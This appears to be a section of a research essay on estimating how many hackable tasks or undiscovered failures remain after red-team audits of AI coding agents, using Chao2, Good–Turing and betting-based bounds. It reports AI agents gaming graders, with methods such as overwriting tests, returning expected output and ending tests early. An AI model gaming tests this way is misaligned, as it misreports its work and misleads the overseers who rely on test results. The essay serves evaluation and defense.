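Rajan's audit of coding tests provides enough information for a worked example. The stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in three runs on the same 49 tasks. It hacked 35 different tasks in at least one run and 29 in at least two, which is enough to work out the rest:

1. Six tasks were hackable in exactly one run, since 35 − 29 = 6.
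2. The three runs produced 28 + 29 + 28 = 85 finds, and these six tasks account for six of them. The other 29 tasks account for 79.
3. If all 29 had come up exactly twice, they would account for 58. The remaining 21 finds must come from tasks hacked in all three runs, so 21 tasks came up three times and eight came up twice.

A version of Chao's formula called Chao2 applies when each run can find many things at once. It counts runs instead of individual finds, so the factor in front becomes 2/3:

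**35 + (2/3) × 6² / (2 × 8) = 36.5**

(Böhme leaves this factor out of Chao2, which makes little difference with millions of inputs. With three runs, leaving it out would raise the estimate to 37.25.)

The estimate suggests that this attacker had nearly run out of tasks it could hack. A related formula in Böhme's paper predicts that a fourth run would find about 0.9 new tasks, a prediction that another run could test.

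Three runs are a small sample, though. If two of the eight tasks hacked in two runs had been hacked in only one, the estimate would rise from 36.5 to 38.6. Eriksson describes the Good–Toulmin estimator as the usual way to predict how many new items another sample of the same size or smaller will contain. For three more runs, the formula is the number of tasks hacked once, minus the number hacked twice, plus the number hacked three times. This gives 6 − 8 + 21 = 19 new tasks, which is impossible because only 14 remain. Predicting for a sample larger than the original is harder still, and Chatterjee and colleagues warn that the raw formula then becomes unstable.

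Even a perfect estimate would cover only the tasks this attacker can hack. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found 11 hackable tasks in its single run. If it had run twice more and found the same 11 each time, Chao2 would have estimated that none remained, because no task was found only once. Yet Sonnet 5.5 later hacked 35. Böhme likewise notes that an estimate for a fuzzer covers only the inputs that particular fuzzer can generate.

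### Why a diversity search breaks the method

These estimates all need repeated, random draws from a process that stays the same, because they treat repeats as evidence that little is left to find. A diversity-seeking search penalises repeats, so a lack of them doesn't indicate how much is left. For this reason, Böhme excludes testing tools that aim for a new path with every input.

The 30-round hockey search listed 19 strategies, each found only once because later agents earned nothing for copying earlier ones. Good–Turing would therefore put the chance that the next strategy is new at 19 out of 19, or 100%, although few of the later rounds had produced a new one. When no strategy has been found twice, Chao2 replaces its usual term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, where f₁ is the number found once. This would add 171 undiscovered strategies, for a total of 190, but only because the search didn't reward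 repeats.

A better approach is to run the whole search several times from independent starts, without passing the list of known strategies from one search to the next. Each complete search then counts as one draw, like each of Rajan's attacker runs, and the same strategy can turn up in more than one search. This takes much more compute, because every search starts from scratch. The estimate would also cover only the strategies that search method can find.

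The estimates also need a clear rule for when two finds count as the same. Suppose an attacker submits ten cheating programs, of which four overwrite the tests, four return the expected text and two end the tests early. Grouping them by method gives three kinds, each seen at least twice, so the estimated chance that the next program is a new kind is zero. Grouping them by exact wording gives ten kinds, each seen once, so the estimate is 100%. Rajan avoided this problem by counting tasks instead of exploits.

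Even experts can find it hard to apply such a rule. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomists comparing two pictures of bumblebees could tell whether both showed the same species only 60% of the time. For exploits, a practical rule is to treat two as the same if one repair would block both.

### Bounds on undiscovered failures

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers that rule as one option for deciding whether an AI system's failure is new. Its main contribution concerns when to stop testing. A developer who checks an estimate after every test and stops once it looks low enough may have stopped during a lucky streak. The paper's method produces an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks.

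It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold u. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each test multiplies it by:

**1 + λ · (u − x)**

Here x is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With u at 10% and λ at 0.5, a test with no new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and a test with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance of a new failure were still 10% or more, the gambler could not expect to profit and would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20 is therefore strong evidence that the chance is lower. Getting there takes 62 tests in a row without a new failure, and each new failure cancels the gain from about 12 such tests. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

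Li and colleagues tested the method on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the true chance stayed below the method's upper limit throughout the first 3,000 sessions, which is above the guaranteed 95%. The limits were also tighter than those based on Good–Turing.

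A 10% limit is still loose for a serious exploit. Establishing a limit of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests, even if none reveals a failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how costly a failure would be, and that no sampling method can rule out an extremely unlikely but catastrophic failure.

They allow testers to try some tasks more often than users would, provided the testers know the difference in frequency and it stays within a fixed limit. But this allowance applies to choosing tasks for a fixed system. A diversity-seeking search also changes the policy, and nobody knows how often ordinary training would produce the policies it finds.

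The result also depends on who or what does the sampling. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing formula to reports from people testing software before release, so its result is about users. The same formula applied to a fuzzer's finds is about the fuzzer's inputs. For trained agents, repeated ordinary training runs would give the chance that the next run produces an unseen exploit, which is part of training likelihood. Repeated attacks would only indicate how much that attacker has left to find.

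The "upper bound" in their title holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. A developer deciding whether to release a product needs a limit that holds with high probability, which Li and colleagues provide.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate the value of what a search has missed, not just how much. They used four methods to propose measurable features that predict which texts people prefer, such as how many failing tests a code change fixes, and pooled the results. Their limit on the predictive value of the undiscovered features is:

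**value still missing ≤ G · μ/(1 − μ) + s · v**

G is the improvement from the latest round of proposals, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the latest round improved predictions by one percentage point and 20% of its proposals were new, the first term is 0.25 percentage points. This term is based on the assumption that searches tend to find the most valuable features first, so the second term allows for s exceptions worth up to v each. A single exception worth three percentage points would raise the limit to 3.25 percentage points.

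An auditor could replace predictive value with harm, but the second term would then probably dominate. A search won't necessarily find the most harmful exploits first, and the auditor would have to guess how harmful an undiscovered one could be.

Spangher and colleagues also check their limit by cutting each search off at every round and comparing the limit at that point with what the later rounds added. Any exploit search could include this check with almost no extra work, since the data already exist.

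### What to report

A report on how much an objective leaves open should state the number found as a lower bound, along with the searcher, the budget, the distance and an estimate of what remains. For the larger of Rajan's two attacks, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | At least 35 of 49 tasks accept a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution |
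| Searcher | Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown the tests and part of the reference |
| Budget | Three runs, with up to three patches per task in each |
| Distance | Any difference in results on 6 to 12 inputs |
| Estimate of what remains | One or two more tasks for this attacker, based on only three runs, and no estimate for a stronger one |

How distance is defined matters as much as the count. If the definition had included only differences on inputs that the issue mentions, the three runs would have found 12, 11 and 9 tasks. Even those patches aren't necessarily wrong, so a report should also give the number that a reviewer judged to be cheats.

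A search that finds nothing should be reported with the same details. For example, Rajan's agent never managed to cheat on 61 scientific tasks. If those were a random sample of similar tasks, we could be 95% confident that the agent would manage to cheat on fewer than about 5% of such tasks in a single attempt of up to an hour. That limit would apply to this agent and not to the graders, since some of them had gaps the agent didn't find.
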